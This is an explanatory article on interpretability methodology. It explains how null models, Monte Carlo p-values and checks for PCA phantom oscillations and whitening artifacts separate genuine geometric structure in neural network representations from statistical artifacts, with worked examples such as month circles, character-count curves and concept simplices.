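# Telling genuine internal structure from artifacts when interpreting neural network representations

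## What a claim about shape in activations says, and what can make it false

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, this list has 4,096 entries for every token (a word or a piece of one), so each token gives one point in a 4,096-dimensional space. To learn how a network encodes months, moods or places, researchers feed it many inputs, collect the activations at one layer and study the resulting set of points, called a point cloud. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the way its activations encode them. The cloud may have a shape that people can interpret, even though they can't interpret a single list of 4,096 numbers.

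The simplest claim about such a cloud is that a concept has a direction, meaning that, for example, the points for negative film reviews lie towards one end of a straight line and those for positive reviews towards the other. A cluster claim is that the points for inputs of one sort lie close together and apart from the rest. Points may also follow a curve, as those for years of history do in some models, and the curve may close into a circle. A dimension claim is about the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, which can be far below 4,096. A similarity claim compares two clouds, from two networks or from a network and a brain, and scores how similarly the same inputs are arranged in each.

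*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a famous small example of a circle. It reports planes in the activation spaces of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, on which the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. The twelve months are arranged the same way.

Even this claim is ambiguous. It could mean that seven points are in the right order, or that they lie on a continuous ring where the positions between Monday and Tuesday are also meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the stronger reading, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with tens of thousands of snippets of web text ending in a weekday. The activations formed seven clusters, with nothing on the arcs between them. This result is consistent with the days being in order but contradicts the continuous ring,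 at least for weekdays.

### Four meanings of "genuine"

Someone who calls the month circle genuine may mean any of four things:

- Presence: the circle is in the point cloud beyond sampling noise, so a fresh set of prompts would show it again.
- Training: the network acquired the circle by learning, and the same network with random weights would lack it.
- Input statistics: the circle goes beyond simple facts about the training data, such as how often each word occurs or which words occur near each other.
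- Use: the network relies on the circle to produce its output.

The evidence that the months form a ring in calendar order is very strong, because twelve points can be arranged around a ring in 19,958,400 different orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same, and only one of those is calendar order. The evidence that this order comes from training is also strong. In an untrained network, the month names are interchangeable provided each is a single token, so random weights are no more likely to put April next to May than next to October, and calendar order could arise only by chance.

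The first difficulty is that input statistics can produce a shape in activations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted how often pairs of month names occur near each other in text and found that the frequency depends approximately only on the interval between the months. When a table of numbers has that property around a cycle, its eigenvectors (the basic patterns it can be decomposed into) are sine and cosine waves. Word embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from such pair counts, store the strongest of these patterns, and one sine and one cosine together make a circle. The predicted circle matches both simple word embeddings and large language models. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the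 proof to other symmetries and derived, among other shapes, a sphere for objects in the night sky.

So the month circle is not evidence of anything richer than word-pair counts. It is still real structure that training produced, and the network might depend on it.

To test whether the network depends on a shape in its activations, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, using the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts fourteen to February. It does not turn halfway round the month circle, as one might expect. When the researchers copied the model's internal result for "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, the model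 tended to answer February.

Engels and colleagues, however, reported interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that suggested the models do use the circles. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that pushing activations along a fitted curve moved the outputs along a matching path, while pushing them in a straight line gave unnatural outputs. The findings on the two sides probably conflict less than they seem to, because August's position on the circle can affect the answer even if the network does its addition elsewhere. The claim that the network uses the circle is too vague to test until someone specifies the computation.

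Other claims fail earlier, when the trained model is compared with an untrained one. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports scores for how well language models' activations predict human brain responses to sentences. Models trained on program code had positive scores, but these were close to the scores of an untrained network with the same architecture. The similarity between the code models and brains was present in the data, but training on code contributed little to it.

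*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies four related criteria, somewhat different from the four above, to arithmetic in three language models. It tests whether a quantity is decodable from the activations, whether the points form a specific shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself or is inherited from a related one, and whether the output depends on the shape. The last digit of a product, for example, can inherit its shape from the last digits of the two factors, because it depends entirely on them. Without any preprocessing of the activations, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity were decodable. Of the 1,330 cases that received a verdict on inheritance, 81% were inherited, and only 46 met all four criteria. The thresholds are strict, so 46 is probably an undercount. The more useful finding may be that inherited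 shapes affected the output about as often as the others did, so failing one test does not rule out passing the next.

### Null models and p-values

Intuition is a poor guide to what counts as surprising in high dimensions. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give the example of the Gaussian distribution. In one or two dimensions, most of its points lie near the middle, but in high dimensions they lie in a thin shell. With 4,096 independent coordinates of unit variance, a typical point is about 64 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. A researcher who found activations in such a shell might report a discovery, even though pure noise would produce the same shape.

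To test whether noise could produce the claimed structure, researchers compare the real activations with data from a null model. A null model is a way of generating data or networks that keeps some properties of the original but destroys the claimed structure. Researchers choose a statistic (a number that measures the structure) and compute it on both the real and the null data. The p-value is the probability, if the null model were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, not the probability that the null model is true.

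Suppose the seven days of the weekday ring appear in calendar order around their common centre on some plane. The null model assigns the day names to the seven points at random. Of the 5,040 possible assignments, 14 give calendar order (seven starting positions, two directions), so the p-value is 14/5,040, or about 0.003. That holds if the researcher chose the plane in advance. If the researcher could instead choose any of the ten planes formed by pairs of the five leading principal components (the directions along which the cloud varies most), the chance under the null model of finding calendar order in at least one could be as high as 0.028.

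Listing every shuffle is rarely possible, so researchers draw a random sample of B null results. The Monte Carlo p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real result as one of the draws. If the null model were true, the real result would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 draws, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20 and no null result as large as the real one, p = 1/21, about 0.048. If one null result matches or beats the real one, p = 2/21, about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty draws are therefore barely enough to show significance, while a hundred can bring p down to 0.0099. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish in which standard analyses found apparent responses to photographs of people,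 recommends this formula for interpretability in general, with randomly initialized networks among the possible null draws.

A common mistake is to leave out the ones added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value formula. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016), many software packages then return a p-value of exactly zero. A complete list of shuffles could never give that result, because it always includes the original arrangement. A zero also stays zero under any correction for the number of tests that multiplies the p-value. According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact, under a condition on the null hypothesis, when the random shuffles are all effectively distinct and none reproduces the original. The guarantee holds only approximately for null models fitted to the cloud under test, such as a Gaussian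 with the same covariance.

### What each null model can test

A small p-value counts against one particular null model and no other. The seven below recur in the literature.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shuffle | The cloud itself and the number of points per label | The link between labels and positions | Presence, for claims that involve labels |
| Coordinate permutation (each coordinate shuffled across points) | The values in each coordinate | Covariance and all other relations between coordinates | Presence, beyond independent coordinates |
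| Isotropic Gaussian (equal spread in every direction) | The number of points and of dimensions | Everything else | Presence, in its weakest form |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | Mean and covariance | Clusters, loops and other structure beyond covariance | Presence, beyond mean and covariance |
| Shuffled training text | Word frequencies, architecture and training procedure | Which words occur near each other | Input statistics, for word frequency only |
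| Untrained network | Architecture and inputs | Everything learned | Training |
| Partly re-randomized network | Learned weights in some parts, often the token embeddings | Learned weights in the other parts | Training, for the randomized parts |

Some of these are easy to misread. A label shuffle leaves every point where it was, so it can test whether the days are in calendar order but not whether the cloud has a hole in it. "Coordinate permutation" has two meanings. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reorders the coordinates separately for each experimental condition, which keeps the distances within a condition and breaks any direction that several conditions share. That null suits a claim about parallel directions, while the version in the table suits claims about the cloud as a whole.

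The covariance-matched null has a precedent in neuroscience. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes a test, due to Elsayed and Cunningham, in which researchers build artificial recordings with the same means and correlations as the real ones and check whether a rotating pattern of activity is stronger in the real data. The test matches statistics of the recordings, or of the activations, and not of the input, so a circle can exceed its covariance-matched null and still follow from word-pair counts. Shuffling the text can't rule this out either, because it destroys the pair counts along with everything more complex. A shape that disappears under the shuffle needs more than word frequency, but the shuffle can't show how much more.

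None of the null models in the table tests whether the network uses the structure. Testing this requires an intervention with its own controls, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

### Significant and large are different things

*A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks*, a paper on maps of brain wiring, distinguishes between using a null model for inference, which yields a p-value, and for benchmarking, which expresses a feature's size relative to its usual size under the null. A result can be strong by one of these measures and weak by the other.

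Figures from *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) show how far an effect's size and its statistical significance can diverge. The paper uses a form of curvature that measures, roughly, how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent points overlap. In GloVe, a set of word embeddings, the curvature averages 0.167, against 0.075 for the covariance-matched null. The excess is 0.092, or 45 standard deviations of the null. In Word2Vec, another set, it averages 0.134 against 0.052, an excess of 0.082, or 146 standard deviations. Word2Vec's excess is smaller but amounts to more than three times as many standard deviations because its null draws vary less. Word2Vec does have the larger effect if size is measured as a ratio to the null, at 2.6 against 2.2 for GloVe. The spread of a null typically shrinks as the number of points grows, and no real cloud is exactly Gaussian, so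 with enough points almost any embedding will differ from a Gaussian by a statistically significant amount.

Counting in standard deviations can also mean extrapolating far beyond what the null samples establish by rank alone. Quigley draws only ten samples from each null, and by the Monte Carlo formula ten draws cannot give a p-value below 1/11, about 0.09. A figure like 146 standard deviations is such an extrapolation, though with a gap that wide the direction of the difference is hardly in doubt. Smaller gaps deserve more suspicion, because two samples of words from the same embedding came out three null standard deviations apart. Quigley therefore treats anything within about seven as provisional.

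A large and significant excess over one null doesn't guarantee an excess over another. Quigley also trained skip-gram, the kind of algorithm behind Word2Vec, on a slice of Wikipedia and found a curvature excess of 0.101 over the covariance-matched null. Skip-gram retrained on the same text with the words shuffled, so that word order carried no meaning, still showed an excess of 0.092 over its own null, 91% of the original figure.

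## Smooth curves that principal component analysis draws from noise

A plot of activations can show only two or three coordinates at a time, and researchers usually choose them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes a table with one row per point and one column per coordinate, and subtracts each column's mean so that the points are centred on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most. Each later component is the direction that captures the most remaining variance while staying at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. A point's score on a component is its coordinate along that direction, and a PCA plot shows the scores on two or three components.

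PCA uses only the mean and covariance of a set of points, so very different point clouds can have the same principal components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) gives three such clouds: a single Gaussian, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. PCA is easier to misread when the points come in an order, because the scores can then form smooth waves even if every step from one point to the next was random.

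### From a random walk to a cosine

A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step each time, so x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives what PCA does to such a walk when it has far more dimensions than steps.

Take steps of typical length one. In high dimensions two independent steps are almost exactly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. The dot product of two positions then simply counts the steps they have in common:

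x_s · x_t ≈ min(s, t)

The randomness has dropped out. Once centred, this n × n table of dot products has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a constant, and its eigenvectors give the scores. The inverse of the min(s, t) table takes second differences, replacing each entry v(t) of a sequence with 2v(t) − v(t−1) − v(t+1). Its eigenvectors are therefore sequences proportional to their own second differences, which are sine and cosine waves. Centring leaves only the cosines that are flat at both ends:

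v_k(t) ∝ cos(πkt/n), with eigenvalue λ_k = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to about n²/6, and component k holds a share of about

λ_k / (n²/6) ≈ 6/(π²k²)

That gives 61% of the variance to the first component, 15% to the second and 7% to the third. The first twelve together account for about 95%, even though the walk had no preferred direction.

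The scores on component k go through k half-waves over the walk. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous figure, the curve that a point traces when its horizontal and vertical positions oscillate at different frequencies. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the second component plotted against the first is a parabola. The third plotted against the first is an S-shaped cubic.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the scores generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The distribution of the steps hardly matters as long as they average zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. The curves fade if earlier steps gradually lose their influence on the walk's position. When each step also pulled the position a tenth of the way back to the origin, the curves became unrecognizable.

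The paper also applied PCA to a real training run of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. PCA of its parameters over 1,500 consecutive steps from the middle of training gave almost the same pictures as a random walk, except that steady drift added some variance to the first component. The network reached 71% accuracy on held-out images, so it was certainly learning. A parabola in such a plot is therefore not evidence for or against learning.

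Researchers need further evidence that a random walk would not produce. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to the behaviour of small networks throughout training. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the paths bend towards ridge regression before turning towards another solution. The paper acknowledges that Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, also gives Lissajous curves. The bend is credible because the same networks' error on unfamiliar tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again.

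### Smoothness and shifts

As with the random walk and the months, waves appear whenever the similarity between two points depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order. Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). As Dyer and Kording explain, Shinn showed that PCA gives oscillating components for signals that are merely smooth in time or space, and for brief signals that occur at shifted times.

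The effect of shifts is easy to reproduce. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) took one random signal of 250 entries and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. The leading components were a sine and a cosine, although the signal was not periodic. This happens because averaging over all shifts leaves a covariance that depends only on the distance between two entries.

*Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* reports a more realistic simulation of 200 motor-cortex neurons that respond to arm movements at slightly different delays. The first two components resembled the responses built into the simulation. All the later ones resembled sines and cosines of increasing frequency, patterns that no individual neuron had.

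Two common checks miss this problem. Holding out half of the data doesn't help, because the other half is just as smooth and produces the same waves. Shuffling the order of the points doesn't help either, because the null model has to keep the smoothness. Shuffling destroys it along with everything else, so any smooth data will pass the test, whether or not it oscillates.

*Learning in brain-computer interface control evidenced by joint decomposition* (2019) uses a null dataset that is as smooth as the original recordings. It splits each recorded channel into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random phase, applies the same shifts to every channel, and adds the waves back together. This removes features tied to a particular moment but preserves the covariance between channels. Each principal component therefore explains the same share of variance in the real and artificial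 data, so this null can't test a claim that a few components hold most of the variance.

Another option is to keep each neuron's smooth response but break the coordination between neurons. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* did this by shuffling the experimental conditions separately for each neuron, using recordings whose PCA plots showed rotating curves. The rotations remained, so they did not depend on neurons coordinating within a condition. Elsayed and Cunningham's surrogate recordings are a stricter test because they match the original recordings' correlations across time, neurons and conditions.

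In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for successive numbers formed a helix on the first three principal components, so they too had to consider whether the curve was an artifact. They note that phantom oscillations typically have a different frequency on each component, with the slower waves explaining more variance.

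Their first defence is that a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy. This is fairly weak evidence, because any smooth curve has most of its variance in a few components. The split of the proton-number vectors into odd and even is better evidence, because smoothness alone would place neighbouring numbers together. The researchers also fitted a helix and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the arcs in the predictions.

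### The curve that counts characters

Activations have natural orders too, such as position in a text, layer, or a running count in the network. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about being fooled by this effect, describes a random walk as the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are already on the current line, but its input tokens don't include character counts. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance. On the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix.

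By the formula above, a random walk would have about 91% of its variance in its first six principal components, so the 95% is unremarkable. The waves are also unsurprising, because Fourier waves captured at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, close to what a phantom oscillation would give.

Gurnee and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain the ripples. Suppose each count's representation must resemble those of its neighbours and be unrelated to those of distant counts. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but dimensions are scarce. In a toy version, they placed the counts around a circle, wrote down the ideal table of similarities and kept only its five leading eigenvectors, which gives the best five-dimensional approximation. The eigenvectors of such a table are Fourier waves, and cutting off the high frequencies causes ringing, in which similarity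 drops below zero at a moderate distance and rises above it again further out. The same ripples developed in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point was attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest.

Ringing, in which similarity falls below zero with distance and then rises above it again, is better evidence of genuine structure than the PCA plot. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it appears in the similarities between average activations and in those between the weights of probes trained to read off the count. A random walk would not produce ringing, because its similarities fall with distance and never rise above zero again once they drop below it.

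A curve through several dimensions can also keep 150 counts distinguishable using activation vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between counts. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so success with such a probe does not show that the representation is a straight line.

The researchers used interventions to test whether the model uses this structure. Removing the leading components of the count averages from one early layer greatly increased the model's error only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. They also edited a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracting the average activation for 42 and adding the average for another count. Making this edit only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether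 the model broke the line.

These experiments show that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, although interventions can mislead, but swapping averages might work equally well if the counts formed some other shape there. The evidence that the shape matters comes from the attention heads, which compare one token with earlier ones. Certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. A random head in the same layer did not align the count and line-width curves this way. Such a comparison needs more than one dimension, because a linear operation on a single dimension can only stretch or shift it.

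Calling this curve either "real" or "an artifact" is misleading. The PCA scores are true coordinates of the points, but a wave in them doesn't imply that the data have a rhythm or that the network arranged them specially, because a wave can follow automatically from smooth similarity. Later layers can still compute with the wave, since they receive the activations whatever the reason for their shape. An untrained network would be the natural comparison for testing whether training produced the smoothness.

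### Paths from layer to layer

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) treated the activations for one prompt at successive layers as a path in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They followed 150 prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, and found that paths for reasoning prompts turned more sharply between layers (0.71 to 0.83 radians on average) than paths for simple rewordings (0.27 to 0.31). Prompts from the same category also moved closer together, relative to other prompts, in the middle and late layers. They take four controls as confirmation that these effects come from learned computation.

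| Control | Reported result | Could it expose a random walk? |
|---|---|---|
| Random category labels | Convergence by category falls to about zero | No: every path stays as it was |
| Untrained network | Curvature differences between prompt types shrink to under 0.05 radians | Partly: it would reveal smoothness due to the architecture |
| Shuffled layer order | Trends with depth disappear | No: a random walk would lose its trends too |
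| PCA, UMAP and t-SNE compared | The pictures agree | No: all three start from the same points |

Pandey and colleagues computed their measurements in the full space and used PCA only for pictures, so PCA can't have produced the measurements. But a random walk also has a characteristic geometry in the full space. Its independent steps meet at about 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. The real paths are much straighter than that, so a fair null model would need to include some drift.

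The similarity between adjacent layers could more easily be an artifact. In a random walk from zero, the cosine similarity of successive positions rises from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87 over the first few steps. In GPT-2 it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. Accumulation alone could produce this rise, but not the later drop to between 0.60 and 0.70, at least if the steps are constant in size. The comparison with untrained networks doesn't resolve this, because their similarity stayed above 0.92 throughout, which means their steps were much smaller relative to their positions than the trained network's. The missing control is a walk with random directions and the trained network's step lengths.

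The paper also reports that the separation between an ambiguous word's activations in two contexts grows with depth, 5.6-fold in GPT-2. Two random walks would separate too, so the matched unambiguous pairs, which barely separated, are a useful control. But the figure caption for this result attributes a 6.5-fold separation to "mock data", so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

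### Maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP, the other two methods in the table, try to keep points that are close neighbours in the full space close together on a flat map. Such a map can suggest which points are neighbours. The gaps between groups, the sizes of groups and the overall layout are much less reliable, because the methods sacrifice large distances to preserve small ones.

In a UMAP plot, prompts about animals start out scattered and gather in a compact region by the last layers. Pandey and colleagues fitted the map to layer 0 alone. UMAP places a new point near the fitted points it most resembles, so late activations far from everything in layer 0 could land together whatever their true distances. Pandey and colleagues also tested for grouping in the full space by subtracting the average distance within a category from the average distance to prompts outside it. In GPT-2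 this difference peaked at 0.41, compared with 0.02 for shuffled categories. That supports grouping by category, but not necessarily the gathering in the plot, because the difference also grows when categories move apart.

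## Concepts as simplices, a structure that random vectors also show

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more exact claim about shape than grouping by category does. It reports that a language model's vector for "mammal" is its vector for "animal" plus a component at right angles to it, and that categories such as mammal, bird and fish sit at the corners of a simplex, a shape like a triangle or tetrahedron. The paper won first prize at a 2024 workshop on interpretability, but critics then got the same pictures from lists of random words.

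### Concept vectors and their right angles

The claim concerns the last step of the model's computation. The final layer produces an activation λ(x) for the text x so far, and the model stores a fixed vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of the next token depends on the dot products between the two:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

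The point cloud therefore consists of unembeddings, one per token, not activations. Gemma-2B, the Google model used for most of the results, has about 256,000 unembeddings in 2,048 dimensions.

Angles between unembeddings have no fixed meaning. Anyone can stretch the space of the unembeddings, shrink the space of the activations to match, and leave every probability as it was. Park and colleagues therefore need a rule for choosing the coordinates. Their rule is whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding and rescales the cloud until it varies equally in every direction:

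g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

The rule comes from earlier work by the same group. They argued that if a writer can vary two concepts independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, the concepts should be at right angles.

A concept vector ℓ_animal is a direction that, when added to the activation, makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. This strict condition requires the dot product of ℓ_animal with g(y) to be the same positive number for every animal word and, once the origin is in the right place, zero for every other word.

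The right angles follow from that. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal separates mammals from other animals. Since adding ℓ_animal must not change the odds between those two groups, the two vectors have to be orthogonal (at right angles) in the whitened coordinates:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

Similar reasoning makes the contrast between plant and animal orthogonal to the contrast between mammal and reptile. The vectors for a set of categories form a simplex if the model can give those categories any mixture of probabilities. To do so, the model must be able to raise the probability of one category without changing the relative odds of the others, which would be impossible if three of the vectors lay on a line.

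These results are proved only for models in which such vectors exist, so the experiments have to establish whether they do. Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each concept, they collected the tokens that fall under it and used linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which the tokens' average is far from zero compared with their spread. In Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as predicted.

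They also tested the effect of adding the parent contrast to the activation. Moving from plant towards animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed those of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The standard deviation was about 1.2 in both cases. The test involves no computation by the model beyond the final dot product, although it resembles an intervention. Whatever the text, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembeddings. The researchers also fitted these vectors to the same words on which they measured the effect, which matters a great deal in 2,048 dimensions.

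### Joy, sadness and "random 1"

The criticism began with a blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. A longer post by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, continued it and included proofs. The critics ran the original code on new word lists.

One set of word lists covered emotions, with words such as "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. The critics expected joy words to have negative values on the sadness axis, because joy and sadness are opposites. Instead, the joy words gathered around zero, much as unrelated animals had in the original plots. Another set had five nonsense categories, such as "Random 1", which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories showed the same right angles and formed as clear a simplex as the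 animals did. Golechha and colleagues then replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones, as in an untrained network, and the animal categories still showed both the right angles and the simplex.

A likely reason, raised in a reader's comment on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, is that the plotted words also determined the axes. Every mammal word helped define both the animal direction and the mammal direction, so mammals were almost certain to score highly on both. The same applies to "toaster" and "random 1".

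### Right angles in high dimensions

If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that one of two random unit vectors points along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.022 in Gemma-2B's 2,048. In spaces this large, two random directions are almost always within a degree or two of a right angle.

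Whitening pushes any cloud of vectors towards this condition, and reaches it fully when there are fewer vectors than dimensions. In that case, it turns any k points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) into a regular simplex, with a cosine of −1/(k − 1) between any two vectors. Golechha and colleagues describe the whitened vectors as exactly orthogonal, which is true if the mean is not subtracted and nearly true otherwise when k is large.

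Any invented hierarchy then passes the test. In the critics' example there are six tokens, a to f. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". If a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then

ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and ℓ_lant = a

With orthogonal unit vectors, ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant is 1/3. The squared length of ℓ_blegg is 3/9, which is also 1/3. So ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0, although the words mean nothing. (The blog post adds the vectors instead of averaging them, and for sums this particular equation fails, but the point stands.)

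Gemma-2B has about 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its unembeddings can't all be orthogonal, but whitening brings them as close to orthogonal as possible on average. For a centred cloud with covariance matrix C, the average squared length of a vector is the sum of C's eigenvalues, and the average squared dot product between two vectors is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a given sum of eigenvalues, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and whitening sets them all to 1. Both averages then equal d, the number of dimensions. If the vectors have similar lengths, the typical cosine is √d/d = 1/√d, the same as for random directions.

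But that average covers about 33 billion pairs of tokens, nearly all of which are unrelated words. "Cat" and "dog" can remain close together without noticeably affecting it. So whitening explains why unrelated concepts are orthogonal, but it doesn't imply that related ones must be.

Any k + 1 points in general position form a k-dimensional simplex, and random points are in general position with probability one. Four concept vectors form a tetrahedron for the same reason that three dots on a sheet of paper form a triangle. If the vectors are also nearly orthogonal and about equally long, the simplex is nearly regular.

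It is also uninformative that no category falls inside the convex hull of others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of a few points in 2,048 dimensions is flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, so a random point has no chance of landing in it. Even the hull of 256,000 random unit vectors would not contain another random unit vector. That vector's dot product with itself is 1, but its largest dot product with any of the others would be only about 0.1, and its dot product with a weighted average of them can't be larger than that. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi which implies that a random point would have a reasonable chance of landing in the hull only with on the order of 2^1024/2048 points, a number with about 300 digits.

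The remaining feature, the neat gathering of words at the corners, appears because the same words are used for fitting and plotting. The whitened vectors have an average squared length of d, so the average of n unrelated words has a length of about √(d/n). Each word contributes to this average and therefore lies some way along it. With 100 random words in 2,048 dimensions, their positions along their own average centre on 4.5, with a spread of about 1, while all other words centre on zero, so the hundred words look like a distinct cluster although they have nothing in common.

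The same arithmetic applies to the plant and animal test. Moving from one random category of 100 words to another would raise the log-odds by about 6.4. The log-odds between two subsets of the same category would change by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Park and colleagues reported 5.13 for the parent contrast and −0.06 for the child, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so made-up categories would probably have passed the test too.

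### Park's reply and the new baselines

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, pointed out in an October 2024 comment under the earlier post that the critics' plot contained no estimate of a joy vector. It showed only joy words on axes derived from sadness and from all the emotions. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions, so the two are neither orthogonal nor opposed.

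The theory predicts a positive cosine between the vectors for joy and sadness. Both are emotions, so their vectors should share the component for emotion, as mammal and bird share the component for animal. The authors also argued that some texts make both words more likely. The critics still worry that one can't steer a model in both directions if opposites don't have opposite vectors. This seems overstated, since one can still steer either way along the difference between the joy and sadness vectors.

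Park accepted that the original experiments had too few baselines, and version 2 of the paper added several. One replaced the real parent with a randomly chosen concept. Another shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, so that "mammal" got a random set of vectors that was still a subset of the set for "animal". The researchers also repeated the comparison with a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's.

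The last column of this table gives the cosine expected if all word vectors were random and a concept's vector were the average of its words' vectors.

| Comparison | Cosine between parent and child minus parent | Expected from random word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Real parent, all words | Close to 0 | 0 |
| Random concept as parent | Far from 0 | About −0.71 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | Close to 0 | 0 |
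| Shuffled vectors, 70% of words | About −0.2 | −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, −0.14 if five times |
| Real parent, 70% of words | Close to 0 | The same as for shuffled vectors |

The random-parent result is weak evidence for the conclusion Park and colleagues draw from it, that the right angles are not merely a product of high dimensions. For two vectors of equal length with cosine ρ, the cosine in the table is −√((1 − ρ)/2). If the two are unrelated, and so nearly orthogonal, this is about −0.71. High dimensions therefore produce the same large negative value that was supposed to rule them out as the explanation. The comparison does show that a child's vector is related to its real parent's, but the words they share guarantee that.

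The shuffled vectors also gave right angles when the researchers used all the words, which confirms this. The paper's appendix derives that result from set inclusion, as in the "blegg" example.

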